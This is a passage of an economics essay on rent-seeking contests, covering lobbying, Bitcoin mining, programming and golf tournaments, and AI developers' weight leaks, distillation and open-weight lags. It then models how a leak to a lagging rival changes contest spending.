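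Ansolabehere and colleagues conclude that most contributors give because they care about politics or because a friend asked, much as they give to charity, and not to win a prize. About 21 million Americans gave an average of 115 dollars each in the 2000 elections, too little to buy a private favour. The 94 top executives they studied gave about 0.05 percent of their pay to politics, close to the 0.04 percent of national income that went to campaigns overall. If giving is a form of consumption, it should grow with income and not with the size of government. *Why Is There So Little Money in Politics?*, an earlier version of the paper by Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, reports that contributions have not risen appreciably as a share of national output in over 100 years, although government has grown enormously. This explains total giving well, but the firms that do give seem to act as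 investors, and their low spending still needs an explanation.

Diminishing returns to the prize are another possible explanation. *Rent dissipation in share contests* (Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris, 2020) studies contests in which each contestant receives a share of the prize in proportion to its effort and values each extra dollar less than the last. Contestants then spend more than a small prize is worth but only a small fraction of a large one, which would reconcile overspending in the laboratory with low spending on lobbying. Suppose the value of winnings rises with their square root. A prize 10,000 times as large then draws 100 times as much spending, so the dissipation share falls to a hundredth of what it was, which is a large enough effect to explain the difference. It is less clear that this applies to companies, whose shareholders have little reason to value the second hundred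 million dollars of profit much less than the first.

Policymakers may also design favours so that seeking them wastes less. Tollison cites an argument by William Dougan and James Snyder that interest groups and politicians both gain by turning the costs of rent seeking into transfers. A dinner that a lobbyist buys for an official is partly a transfer, since the official enjoys it. So society may lose even less than the amount spent, although this doesn't by itself explain why spending is low.

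### When several lobbies can win

In Tullock's model only one contestant wins, but a government can grant both a steel tariff and a farm subsidy. Leppälä (2021), in *A partially exclusive rent-seeking contest*, argues that many lobbies are not direct rivals. Each wants its own favour, and a government grants some of them but not all.

In his model each of $n$ groups seeks a separate prize worth $R$. A group's performance is its effort multiplied by luck, and it wins if it comes close enough to the best of the others. A number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 sets how close it has to come: at $\alpha = 0.5$, for example, a group must do more than half as well as the best of the rest. With a particular distribution of luck and $r = 1$, group $i$ wins with probability

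$$p_i = \frac{x_i}{x_i + \alpha\sum_{j\neq i} x_j}$$

At $\alpha = 1$ this is the ordinary raffle. Lower values of $\alpha$ make a rival's spending hurt less. In equilibrium, if a fraction $f$ of the groups is expected to win, each group spends $f(1-f)R$. For ten groups that each want a prize of 100 dollars:

| Expected winners | Each group spends | Total spending | Value of prizes awarded | Share of that value spent |
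|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 90 | 100 | 90% |
| 2 | 16 | 160 | 200 | 80% |
| 5 | 25 | 250 | 500 | 50% |
| 8 | 16 | 160 | 800 | 20% |
| 9 | 9 | 90 | 900 | 10% |

With five winners instead of one, the groups spend a smaller share of what the government hands out but nearly three times as many dollars. With one winner, each group has only a slim chance, and with nine, success is so likely that extra effort adds little. Extra effort helps a group most when its chance of winning is even, so a politician who wants the most lobbying should satisfy half of the lobbies. Someone who looked only at the low dissipation share would underestimate the waste.

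How much of the paradox this can explain depends on the number of groups. The share spent is $1-f$, so a share of 1 percent means that 99 percent of the groups win. Total spending exceeds that of the single-winner contest only if the expected number of winners is below $n-1$, which means the share spent must be above $1/n$. A share of 1 percent together with higher total spending therefore requires more than 100 groups, which is possible for a national legislature. For a market with ten lobbies, the model can bring the share down to a little over 10 percent without lowering the total, and the rest of the gap needs another cause. Leppälä acknowledges that nobody is likely to observe $\alpha$ directly in lobbying, which makes the explanation difficult to test.

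### Bitcoin mining

Governments have occasionally held raffles for valuable rights. In the late 1980s the American communications regulator ran lotteries for mobile telephone licences, and speculators acquired more than 320,000 tickets, according to New America's *The Art of Spectrum Lobbying* (2007). Each ticket required a complicated form, often filled out with a lawyer's help, so paperwork made up much of the expense of entering.

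Bitcoin runs a similar raffle about every ten minutes. Computers called miners guess answers to a numerical puzzle, and the first to find a valid one adds a block of transactions to the shared ledger and collects new coins plus fees. Every guess has the same tiny chance of success, so a miner's chance of winning a block is its share of all the computing power, which is Tullock's formula with $r = 1$. The software adjusts the puzzle's difficulty about every two weeks to keep blocks ten minutes apart, so extra computing power does not create extra coins. A miner's unit cost depends on its electricity price and the efficiency of its machines.

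Miners' costs differ widely, which makes the participation threshold matter. Nick Arnosti and Matthew Weinberg show in *Bitcoin: A Natural Oligopoly* (2019) that if a miner with high costs is active, a miner with lower costs must have a large share of the computing power. An active miner's unit cost $c_i$ must be below the participation threshold $V/Y$, so by the share function a miner with a lower cost $c_j$ has a share of

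$$p_j = 1 - \frac{c_j Y}{V} > 1 - \frac{c_j}{c_i}$$

So a miner whose costs are 20 percent lower than those of an active rival has at least 20 percent of the computing power. They also show that economies of scale, which act like an $r$ above 1, limit the number of active miners to $r/(r-1)$, the same cap that Cornes and Hartley found.

Concentration of this kind does not necessarily save many resources. Suppose one miner has a unit cost of 0.8 and very many others have a unit cost of 1. The lower-cost miner has 20 percent of the computing power, and the dissipation share, which is one minus the sum of squared chances of winning, is about 96 percent. If that miner's unit cost were 0.5, the dissipation share would still be 75 percent, as in the earlier example of one leader facing a thousand weaker rivals.

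Agostino Capponi, Sveinn Olafsson and Humoud Alsabah (2023) argue in *Proof-of-Work Cryptocurrencies* that mining is less concentrated than this because miners have limited capacity. In their model, miners first invest in better hardware and then compete. Because the largest miners can't expand freely, better hardware doesn't necessarily increase their lead, and it can let smaller miners grow and new ones enter. Capacity limits have an effect like that of the limited budgets discussed earlier. If the miner with a unit cost of 0.5 can run only enough machines for 20 percent of the total, less efficient miners fill the gap. Mining becomes less concentrated, but total spending rises from 75 to about 90 percent of the reward.

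*Market Structure in Bitcoin Mining* (June Ma, Joshua Gans and Rabee Tourky, 2018) models mining as a race with free entry. It finds that, for a given reward, free entry alone determines the total resources used, and adjusting the difficulty of the puzzle changes only how long transactions take. Fewer miners would use fewer resources, just as total spending rises with $n$ in a contest between equal contestants. But lower spending would also make the ledger less secure, because an attacker has to outspend honest miners to rewrite it.

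In Bitcoin mining, researchers can observe the reward and the total computing power almost exactly, but they have to estimate costs. A 2025 industry survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance put Bitcoin's electricity use at about 138 terawatt-hours a year and the median miner's electricity price at about 45 dollars per megawatt-hour. At that price, the electricity costs roughly 6.2 billion dollars a year. Since April 2024 miners have received 3.125 new coins per block, or about 164,000 a year. At 65,000 dollars a coin, about the price in mid-2024, these were worth about 10.7 billion dollars. Electricity alone therefore used up nearly 60 percent of the reward, and miners also had to pay for machines, buildings and staff.

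The dissipation share is therefore far higher than in lobbying, as the theory predicts for a contest with many rivals and a known rule. But this is only a rough test, because the estimate uses one median electricity price for thousands of different contracts, and the share changes with the price of Bitcoin. At 100,000 dollars a coin, the same electricity would cost less than 40 percent of the reward until miners had time to install more machines.

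### Innovation contests

Mining rewards only the quantity of effort. The sponsor of a research contest usually wants one excellent answer, so it can gain from an extra contestant even if everyone tries less hard. Kevin Boudreau, Nicola Lacetera and Karim Lakhani (2011) studied this trade-off in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, using data from 9,661 software contests on TopCoder, where programmers compete to write algorithms.

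They found that added competitors lowered the typical contestant's performance, as one would expect if everybody's chance of winning fell, but made it more likely that somebody would find an exceptional solution. The drop in effort mattered more when it was fairly clear how to solve the problem. When the problem was uncertain, effort dropped less, the chance of an exceptional solution mattered more, and the best score rose with the number of competitors.

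Whether adding contestants raises the best score depends on how uncertain the contest is. Suppose a contestant's score is its effort plus luck, with luck spread evenly between 0 and $w$ points. The luckiest of $n$ contestants gets $wn/(n+1)$ points of luck on average. Going from five contestants to ten adds about 7.6 points to the best score if $w$ is 100, but only 0.8 if $w$ is 10. If the added rivals also make everyone's effort fall by 3 points, the best score rises by 4.6 points when $w$ is 100 and falls by 2.2 when $w$ is 10.

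The researchers inferred effort from scores, but contestants may score lower in a crowded contest because they try less hard or because they are more anxious. The researchers also couldn't measure whether total effort rose. If ten programmers each worked 10 percent less than each of five did, the ten would still do 80 percent more work in total. Lower average effort is therefore compatible with the raffle model's prediction that total effort grows with the number of contestants.

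In *Performance Responses to Competition Across Skill Levels in Rank-Order Tournaments*, Boudreau, Lakhani and Michael Menietti (2016) analysed 2,775 contestants in 755 algorithm contests on the same kind of platform. Random assignment prevented stronger programmers from choosing less crowded contests. Most contestants performed worse when there were more competitors, but the most skilled performed better.

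A model in which the best performance wins can explain the pattern. Against a few rivals, an excellent programmer can probably win without trying very hard, but a larger group is more likely to contain somebody nearly as good. Weaker programmers try less in a larger group, as the low-skilled subjects did in Andreoni and Brownback's auctions.

A plain raffle ($r = 1$) fits less well. In a raffle, a contestant whose chance of winning is below one half always spends less when a rival joins, and few programmers in a crowded contest can expect to win more than half the time. Yet the most skilled programmers improved with more rivals, which suggests that these contests are more decisive than a raffle. Results derived for $r = 1$ may therefore predict too little effort from the leaders.

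### Golf and the superstar effect

The programming contests show the effect of adding rivals, while golf offers evidence on the effect of facing one exceptionally strong rival. Jennifer Brown's *Quitters Never Win* (2011) compares other golfers' scores with and without Tiger Woods, who dominated the professional game between 1999 and 2006 but played in only some tournaments. Higher-skilled golfers scored about 0.2 strokes worse in the first round when Woods was playing, and about 0.8 strokes worse over the whole tournament. The effect was larger when Woods was playing well. Brown found no sign that media attention or riskier play explained it.

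Golf's prize structure makes some loss of motivation plausible. A typical tournament paid 18 percent of the prize money to the winner, 10.8 percent to the runner-up and 6.8 percent to third place. If Woods was sure to win, the best of the other players gained 4 percent of the prize money by beating the next best, compared with 7.2 percent when Woods did not play. In the raffle, too, the others reduce their effort when a much stronger contestant enters. But golfers still had good reason to try, since dozens of lower places also paid prizes.

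But the measured effect of 0.2 strokes is small, about 0.3 percent of the 71 or so strokes a professional takes in a round. Nobody observed how hard the golfers practised or concentrated. Woods also tended to choose important tournaments on difficult courses. Brown allowed for differences between courses and players, but a course can be harder in one year than in another.

Robert Connolly and Richard Rendleman re-examined Brown's golf evidence in a 2014 paper and concluded that it did not support a superstar effect. Their finding does not contradict the theory, which predicts discouragement under some rules and not others, but it makes golf weak evidence that a dominant entrant discourages everyone else. The darts matches described earlier are better evidence, because a random draw decided who faced a much stronger opponent.

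## AI industry data: do leaks create viable rivals?

Golfers and programmers bring their own skill to a contest, but companies that build *frontier models*, the most capable AI systems of their day, can also gain strength from a rival's work. A leak exposes work the rival did not want to share, as when an intruder copies its files. In an *open-weight* release, a developer chooses to let anyone download a model's *weights*, the numbers set during training that hold the model's abilities.

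By late 2026 there is good evidence that leaks happen and that several followers are close behind the leaders, but much weaker evidence that leaks keep them close.

### Stolen files and departing staff

In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Helen Toner (2026), who heads a security research centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, explains that anyone who steals a model's weights gets its abilities without the team, the months of research or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training it. But none of the thefts she lists involved weights.

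The best-known weight leaks involved models weaker than the frontier. In March 2023 somebody posted LLaMA, which Meta was sharing only with approved researchers, on 4chan. In January 2024 Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked one of the company's older models. Neither leak created a frontier rival. OpenAI released the much stronger GPT-4 in the same month as the LLaMA leak, and four months later Meta gave away a better model, Llama 2.

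Toner's own examples involve other secrets. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details of how the company develops its technology. Toner was on the board that year, but she cites a *New York Times* report for this account. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American developers, and she thinks much of it could help train advanced models. The best-established case is that of Linwei Ding. An American court convicted him in January 2026 of taking confidential files from Google, many of them about its AI chips. Toner does not claim that a rival has built a better model from any of this material.

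Know-how also spreads when researchers change jobs. According to Toner, they often take algorithmic secrets with them, and such a secret may fit into a single sentence. A lot of this is lawful, since engineers cannot forget what worked. Unlike files, ideas mostly leave no traces that a court can examine, so this channel is the hardest to measure, and it may also be the largest.

### Copying through a model's outputs

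*Distillation* means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers routinely do it with their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is about developers who distil a competitor's model in violation of its terms of use.

In January 2025 OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen evidence of distillation by DeepSeek. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave a much more detailed accusation. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, all Chinese companies. DeepSeek, the most famous of the three, accounts for about one percent of the total. These figures cover only what Anthropic detected on its own service, and nobody outside the company has published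 a check of the attribution.

In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese firms, including those three, of making distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of their development strategy, CyberScoop reported. The agencies also said that distillation shortens development and lowers its cost, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. China's Commerce Ministry rejected the charges. Its spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, as Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. Moonshot declined to comment. When American officials had made a similar charge about Moonshot's Kimi K3 model in July, outside researchers pointed to the lack of evidence, according to Shen (2026) in *AI experts blast US claims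 of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*.

Toner accepts that there is strong evidence of distillation by Chinese companies, but thinks it is probably not the main reason they can follow so closely. Her view and the agencies' are closer than they sound, because a company can organise its work around copying and still owe most of its progress to something else. The accusers have published counts of exchanges, but an estimate of how much weaker the Chinese models would be without those exchanges, which would settle the matter, is missing.

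It is also unclear whether distillation violates anything beyond a contract. The Next Web cites legal analysts who argue that existing intellectual property law does not clearly cover it.

### What developers give away

A newcomer can also make substantial progress without a leak. DeepSeek published the training method of its R1 model together with the weights in January 2025, and OpenAI released an open-weight model that August. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open-weight releases, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

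American firms also learn from Chinese ones this way. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) repeats a report that Thinking Machines, an American startup, used other models, including Moonshot's openly released Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data. In the contest, an open release may strengthen a rival as much as a leak does, but the owner chose to release the model and could decide not to release the next one.

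### How far behind the followers are

Researchers usually measure a follower's lag as the time since a leading closed model, one with private weights, reached the same score. This lag was long in 2023 and 2024. Meta's open-weight Llama-3-405B took over a year to match GPT-4, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*. DeepSeek's R1, however, came only four months after o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

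Since then the lag has stayed at a few months. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of capability, and its *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports a lag of 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. Epoch AI later put the cyber lag at 6 to 7 months for a newer open model.

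These figures may understate how far the followers lag. Developers can tune their models to public tests, and *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private tests. If that is right, the general lag is closer to eight months than four.

The index also gives a rough count of competitive developers. For about a year after GPT-4 appeared in March 2023, no rival clearly passed it. In August 2025, GPT-5 had the best score, 150, and at least five other developers (xAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Anthropic and DeepSeek) had a model within eight points. In late April 2026, OpenAI led again with 159, and at least four others (Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot) were within eight points. Alibaba and Z.ai were about a point outside that range. The margins of error are several points wide, so the exact counts mean little. Still, the field went from one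 clear leader to at least five developers near the top, at least one of which releases its weights.

None of these measures separates leaks from lawful releases or from the followers' own research.

### What it costs to stay in

Epoch AI also estimates the computing power behind some models. The table gives it in units of 10²⁴ arithmetic operations.

| Model | Developer | Released | Score | Training compute |
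|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 126 | 21 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 2025 | 142 | 33 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | DeepSeek | May 2025 | 142 | 4.0 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 147 | 500 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 150 | 66 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 148 | 5.8 |

Followers need much less compute than leaders. DeepSeek matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet three months later with about an eighth of the compute, and Moonshot came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later with about an eleventh. Epoch describes its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 as speculative, but an error large enough to close these compute gaps would be surprising.

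The compute for one training run is only part of an AI developer's costs. DeepSeek reported that training V3, the model underneath R1, took 2,048 Nvidia chips about two months and would have cost 5.6 million dollars at rental prices. That figure excludes earlier research, failed experiments and the cost of serving customers, which takes far more chips than trying out a model. The largest American technology companies were by then each spending tens of billions of dollars a year on data centres and equipment.

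A developer that has copied a leader's weights but owns few chips can use the model itself, which matters a great deal if it wants the model for hacking or weapons research, but it would struggle to sell access. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a thief short of chips could not match OpenAI's prices, except possibly if the stolen model was both unreleased and unusually good for its cost.

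A stolen copy also becomes outdated quickly. If somebody had stolen GPT-5 on its release day in August 2025 and never improved it, Moonshot's freely downloadable Kimi K2.6 would have overtaken it about eight months later, in April 2026. By then OpenAI had released four successors, and the thief would have needed a leading lab's computing power, or another theft, to keep pace.

Copying outputs suits a weak follower better because it can continue for as long as the leader sells access. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If a leader responds to a follower by releasing a better model, the follower can copy that one too. Anthropic argues, in support of American export controls, that copying on this scale itself requires advanced chips. The argument is sound as far as it goes, since a student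 model still has to be trained.

Whether such a developer is a viable rival depends on the prize. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said that companies which distil American models "can never get ahead", according to National Herald's *US-China AI race heats up over alleged model 'distillation'*. If the prize goes to whoever first builds some decisive system, a permanent lag of four to eight months could make further spending pointless. But many customers will accept a slightly worse model at a lower price, and followers are already viable rivals for their business. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, claim that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, whereas Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's fortune.

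In a plain raffle with five equal leaders, another developer would take part only if its unit cost were less than 25 percent above theirs. Yet many developers with far fewer chips keep spending, which suggests either that copying and published methods have cut their costs a great deal or that they are competing for a different prize.

### Spending and releases before and after DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. Epoch AI described it as rivalling OpenAI's o1 model at a thirtieth of the cost. The sudden arrival of a strong, cheap rival is the closest the industry has come to a natural experiment in market entry. Investors expected the leading AI companies to need fewer chips, and on 27 January Nvidia, which makes most of those chips, lost almost 600 billion dollars in market value.

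The leaders did not cut back on capital spending. The table gives the figures, in billions of dollars, that three of the largest spenders reported in their results and forecasts.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | Plan for 2025, as of January–February 2025 | Plan for 2025, as of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 32 | 53 | 75 | 91–93 |
| Amazon | 53 | 83 | about 100 | about 125 |
| Meta | 28 | 39 | 60–65 | 70–72 |
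| Total | 113 | 175 | 235–240 | 286–290 |

Spending rose by about 55 percent in the year before R1. In the weeks after R1, the companies announced plans that implied a rise of about 36 percent for 2025, and by October they had raised this to about 65 percent. So the figures show no drop in spending after R1, and faster growth only later in the year.

R1 probably explains little of that. Companies draw up annual budgets over months, and Meta announced its plan four days after the release. Microsoft had announced on 3 January, before R1, that it would spend 80 billion dollars in its 2025 financial year, and it kept to that plan afterwards. Demand for AI services was also growing quickly, and much of the money went on data centres that these companies rent to others. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their machines, so part of their spending appears in other companies' accounts.

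The pace of releases gives a similar picture. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to R1 by promising to "pull up some releases", direct evidence that a new rival changed a leader's plans. But the first release to follow, o3-mini on 31 January, was already due that month. OpenAI's releases came close together only from November 2025, with five numbered successors to GPT-5 in under six months. Anthropic took 14 months to get from Claude Opus 3 to Opus 4 in May 2025, then released four more versions of Opus within 11 months. These later versions were smaller steps, so progress did not necessarily speed up as much as releases did. Much of that progress came from training models to reason at length before answering, which OpenAI had shown before R1, with o1-preview in September 2024.

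In a raffle with a fixed prize, several equal leaders would each spend a little less when a rival joined. Each of these companies spent more, which suggests that they expected the prize to grow, and a growing prize would hide any cutback that R1 caused. R1 is also an uncertain example of a leak. DeepSeek gave away its own model, but OpenAI's accusation remains unproven.

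## Applying the theory: four ways a leak changes a contest

The industry data cannot isolate the effect of leaks on spending, because budgets, prizes and the number of rivals all grew at once. In the raffle model, we can change one factor and hold the rest fixed. The model's prediction depends on how the leak changes the contest. A leak may lower the rival's cost of effort, give the rival a stock of finished work, or give it a steady flow of copied work. It may also shrink the prize for everyone.

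Take a plain raffle ($r = 1$) for 100 dollars. Two leaders have a unit cost of 1 and spend 25 dollars each. A laggard with a unit cost of 2.5 spends nothing, because the leaders' 50 units of effective effort keep out anyone whose unit cost is 2 or more. Unless the text names a source, the figures below are calculations for this invented contest.

### A leak that makes effort cheaper

Suppose the laggard copies a better method and its unit cost falls from 2.5 to 1.5. It then spends 12.2 dollars and wins 14.3 percent of the time, as in the earlier table of entrants. The leaders cut back slightly, and total spending rises from 50 to 61.2 dollars. The leaders' expected gains fall by about 13 dollars between them. About 2 of those dollars go to the laggard, and the other 11 go to the increase in total spending.

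A smaller leak may have no effect. If it lowers the laggard's unit cost only to 2.1, that cost is still above the threshold and the laggard still spends nothing.

A leak that helps everybody equally does not bring the laggard into the contest either. If a published method lowers all three unit costs by a fifth, the leaders' costs fall to 0.8 and the laggard's to 2, but the entry threshold also falls, to 1.6. The leaders still spend 50 dollars in total, but they get 62.5 units of effort instead of 50.

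### A leak that gives a head start

Konrad (2002), in *Investment in the Absence of Property Rights*, distinguishes a lower cost of effort from a head start, which is free effective effort. He was writing about rulers and managers who defend their positions, but a stolen file can also give the thief a head start. The thief gets work that somebody else has already done, while its marginal cost of effort stays the same.

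Suppose a theft gives the laggard 10 units of effective effort and leaves its unit cost at 2.5. Each leader's share function still gives it $Y - Y^2/100$ units, where $Y$ is total effective effort, and the laggard's 10 units make up the rest:

$$2\left(Y - \frac{Y^2}{100}\right) + 10 = Y \quad\Longrightarrow\quad Y \approx 58.5$$

The laggard spends nothing, because another unit of effort would cost it 2.50 dollars and be worth only about 1.42. The leaders spend 48.5 dollars in total, a little less than before. This is because each leader now faces 34.3 units of effort from its rivals instead of 25, and its best reply in this raffle is largest when its rivals' effort is 25. The laggard still wins 17 percent of the time, more often than it does after the cut in its unit cost. Its expected gain is 17.1 dollars, almost as much as each leader's 17.2.

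The leaders arguably hold the stolen work too, since it came from them. If each leader starts with the same 10 units, the theft still lowers their total spending, from 30 dollars to 28.5.

Larger head starts discourage the leaders more:

| Laggard's head start | Laggard's chance | Total spending | Total effective effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 17% | 48.5 | 58.5 |
| 30 | 42% | 41.1 | 71.1 |
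| 50 | 62% | 30.9 | 80.9 |
| 100 | 100% | 0 | 100 |

#### When the recipient is already competing

A head start replaces an active recipient's own effort one for one. Konrad shows this for two equal contestants. With a prize of 100 dollars and a head start of 10 units, the favoured contestant spends 15 dollars instead of 25, and its rival still spends 25. Each still wins half the time, so a leak from one leader to the other would save the recipient 10 dollars and change nobody's chances.

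Franke, Leininger and Wasser (2018), in *Optimal Favoritism in All-Pay Auctions and Lottery Contests*, extend the result to any number of unequal contestants. They call head starts in a raffle "perfect substitutes for own effort". A contestant's best reply fixes its total score, including the head start, so a larger head start means less effort. They prove that any head start lowers total effort if at least two contestants stay active.

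A theft that gives the laggard both a head start and a lower unit cost can therefore raise or lower total spending. Suppose its unit cost falls to 1.5. Without a head start, it produces 8.2 units and total spending is 61.2 dollars. With a head start of 5 free units, it produces only 3.2 more and total spending is 53.7 dollars. With 10 free units, it has no reason to produce any more, and total spending is 48.5 dollars, the same as with the head start alone.

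The exception that Franke and colleagues find arises when one contestant dominates, for example by valuing the prize at least four times as much as anyone else does. Much lower costs can have the same effect. Suppose one leader with a unit cost of 1 faces one laggard with a unit cost of 9. They spend 9 dollars each, and the leader wins 90 percent of the time. If the laggard steals 25 units, it stops spending, but the leader has a serious opponent and spends 25 dollars. Total spending rises from 18 dollars to 25.

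#### How far to trust one-for-one replacement

The result depends on constant unit costs. If $y$ units cost $y + y^2/20$ dollars, as in an earlier example, two equal contestants produce 11.6 units each. If one of them receives 5 free units, it cuts its own effort by only 3.1 units, because each additional unit costs less when it makes fewer. It then wins 54 percent of the time.

It also depends on adding the head start to effort inside Tullock's formula. Yu (2025), in *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts*, notes that critics can call this ad hoc because no standard account of how contestants perform under uncertainty produces it. Yu derives the formula from axioms, which shows what it assumes but not whether it fits real rivalries. Knyazev and Moser (2024), in *Offsetting Distortion Effects of Head Starts on Incentives in Tullock Contests*, point out that the outcome differs when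 each player's performance is effort plus luck and the best performance wins. In those contests, two otherwise equal players make the same effort even if one has a head start.

Field evidence is thin, but it does not show favoured players trying less hard. In the darts matches Brox and Goller studied, throwing first helped weaker players, and it mattered more when the gap in ability was large. But throwing first gives a player extra turns, which is not quite the same as free points.

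### A leak that never stops

A rival that trains on a leader's outputs gains more when the leader does more. To model this, suppose that a fraction $b$ of each contestant's effort also counts for every other contestant. With $n$ equal contestants and a unit cost of 1, contestant $i$'s chance of winning is

$$p_i = \frac{x_i + b\,(X - x_i)}{\left(1+(n-1)b\right)X} = \frac{1-b}{1+(n-1)b}\cdot\frac{x_i}{X} + \frac{b}{1+(n-1)b}$$

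where $x_i$ is its own spending and $X$ is the total. The last term is a chance of winning that it gets whatever it does. Only the first term responds to spending, so contestants behave as if they were in an ordinary raffle for a smaller prize. Total spending is the ordinary total multiplied by $(1-b)/(1+(n-1)b)$.

| Equal contestants | Spending, no leak | Spending, $b = 0.2$ | Total effective effort, $b = 0.2$ |
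|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 33.3 | 40 |
| 3 | 66.7 | 38.1 | 53.3 |
| 4 | 75 | 37.5 | 60 |
| 5 | 80 | 35.6 | 64 |
| 10 | 90 | 25.7 | 72 |

With a 20 percent leak, a third contestant raises total spending by 4.8 dollars, compared with 16.7 without a leak, and a fourth lowers it. Spending peaks at about $1 + 1/\sqrt{b}$ contestants, which is between three and four when the leak $b$ is 0.2 and eleven when it is 0.01. Total effective effort keeps rising with each entrant, because it includes copied work again for each contestant that uses it.

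In the running example, if all three copy from one another at $b = 0.2$, the laggard still spends nothing but wins 14.3 percent of the time. The leaders spend 28.6 dollars in total. Each leader's expected gain rises from 25 dollars before the leak to 28.6, because copying weakens their incentive to outspend each other.

Leaders lose more if the copying goes one way. Suppose the laggard gets 20 percent of the leaders' effort and they get nothing back. The leaders then spend 41.7 dollars in total, the laggard wins a sixth of the time, and each leader's expected gain falls to 20.8 dollars. The laggard receives 8.3 units, fewer than the 10 in the one-off theft, yet the leaders cut back far more because the amount copied, unlike a past theft, grows with their effort. The threshold falls to 1.67, so a laggard with a unit cost of 1.8, which would otherwise have spent its own money, now relies on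 copying alone.

These figures assume that copying costs nothing. A laggard that needs chips and skilled staff to use what it copies would have to spend something to benefit.

In most published models, spillovers affect payoffs instead of the chance of winning. *A generalized Tullock contest* (Chowdhury and Sheremeta, 2010) gives each of two equal players a benefit proportional to the other's effort, at a rate $\beta_1$ if it wins and $\beta_2$ if it loses. Each then spends $V/(4-\beta_1+\beta_2)$ on a prize worth $V$. If only the loser benefits, at a rate of 0.2, each spends 23.8 dollars on a prize of 100. If only the winner benefits, at the same rate, each spends 26.3. If both benefit equally, the spillover doesn't change spending. Chowdhury and Sheremeta compare a large benefit to losers with research in countries that do not protect intellectual property, where firms have a strong incentive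 to free ride.

*Contests with Rank-Order Spillovers* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 2009) solves the same kind of problem for the all-pay auction, with research races among its motivations. In its model, the same 20 percent benefit to the loser lowers expected total spending from 100 dollars to about 93.7, a 6 percent cut, compared with 5 percent in the raffle. Spillovers of this kind therefore reduce spending much less than copied effort that improves a rival's odds, which cuts two contestants' spending by a third.

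### A leak that shrinks what is left to win

A leak can also reduce the value of winning without changing anyone's strength. If customers can use a free copy of the best model, its owner cannot charge as much for it.

Suppose the winner now gets 80 dollars and each of the other two gets 10, whether they compete or not. Only the difference of 70 dollars is worth fighting for, so the leaders spend 17.5 dollars each, or 35 in total. They would spend the same if the leak destroyed 30 dollars of the prize and gave the losers nothing. The laggard stays out in both cases, because the participation threshold does not depend on the size of the prize. Chowdhury and Sheremeta get the same result for two players, who each spend a quarter of the gap between winning and losing. (This differs from the lobbying model in which each extra winner received a full prize of its own, which could raise total spending.)

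The prize may also shrink as rivals work harder, for instance if each dollar a rival spends takes a dollar off what the winner gets. Two contestants then spend a fifth of the prize each instead of a quarter, which is 40 dollars in total for a 100-dollar prize. Effort can also raise the value of a rival's prize. *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers* (2021) studies unequal contestants whose efforts change the value of each other's prizes, such as lobbyists whose contributions make a politician's favour worth more to an opponent. A contestant whose effort helps its opponent in this way may want to hold back so that the opponent has less reason to compete.

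Konrad's main concern is whether an incumbent will invest in creating a prize it may lose. In his all-pay auction, an incumbent who can match a rival's effort at 40 percent of the cost expects to keep 60 cents of each dollar it adds to the prize. If a leak cuts the rival's unit cost from 2.5 to 1.5 times the incumbent's, the incumbent expects to keep only 33 cents. A head start does not strengthen the incentive to invest unless it is big enough to deter the rival altogether, because its value stays fixed as the prize grows. So leaked methods could reduce investment in the prize while raising spending on the contest for it.

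### Evidence that would tell them apart

| What the leak does | Laggard spends | Leaders spend together | Total spending | Laggard's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no leak) | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0% |
| Cuts its unit cost to 1.5 | 12.2 | 49.0 | 61.2 | 14.3% |
| Gives it a head start of 10 | 0 | 48.5 | 48.5 | 17.1% |
| Gives it 20% of the leaders' effort | 0 | 41.7 | 41.7 | 16.7% |
| Cuts the prize to 70 | 0 | 35 | 35 | 0% |

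The leaders spend less in every row, so we cannot tell from the growth in American companies' capital spending after DeepSeek's R1 which kind of leak occurred. The follower's spending is more useful, because it rises only when the leak makes effort cheaper. Measuring it would take several years of data on a follower's full research budget.

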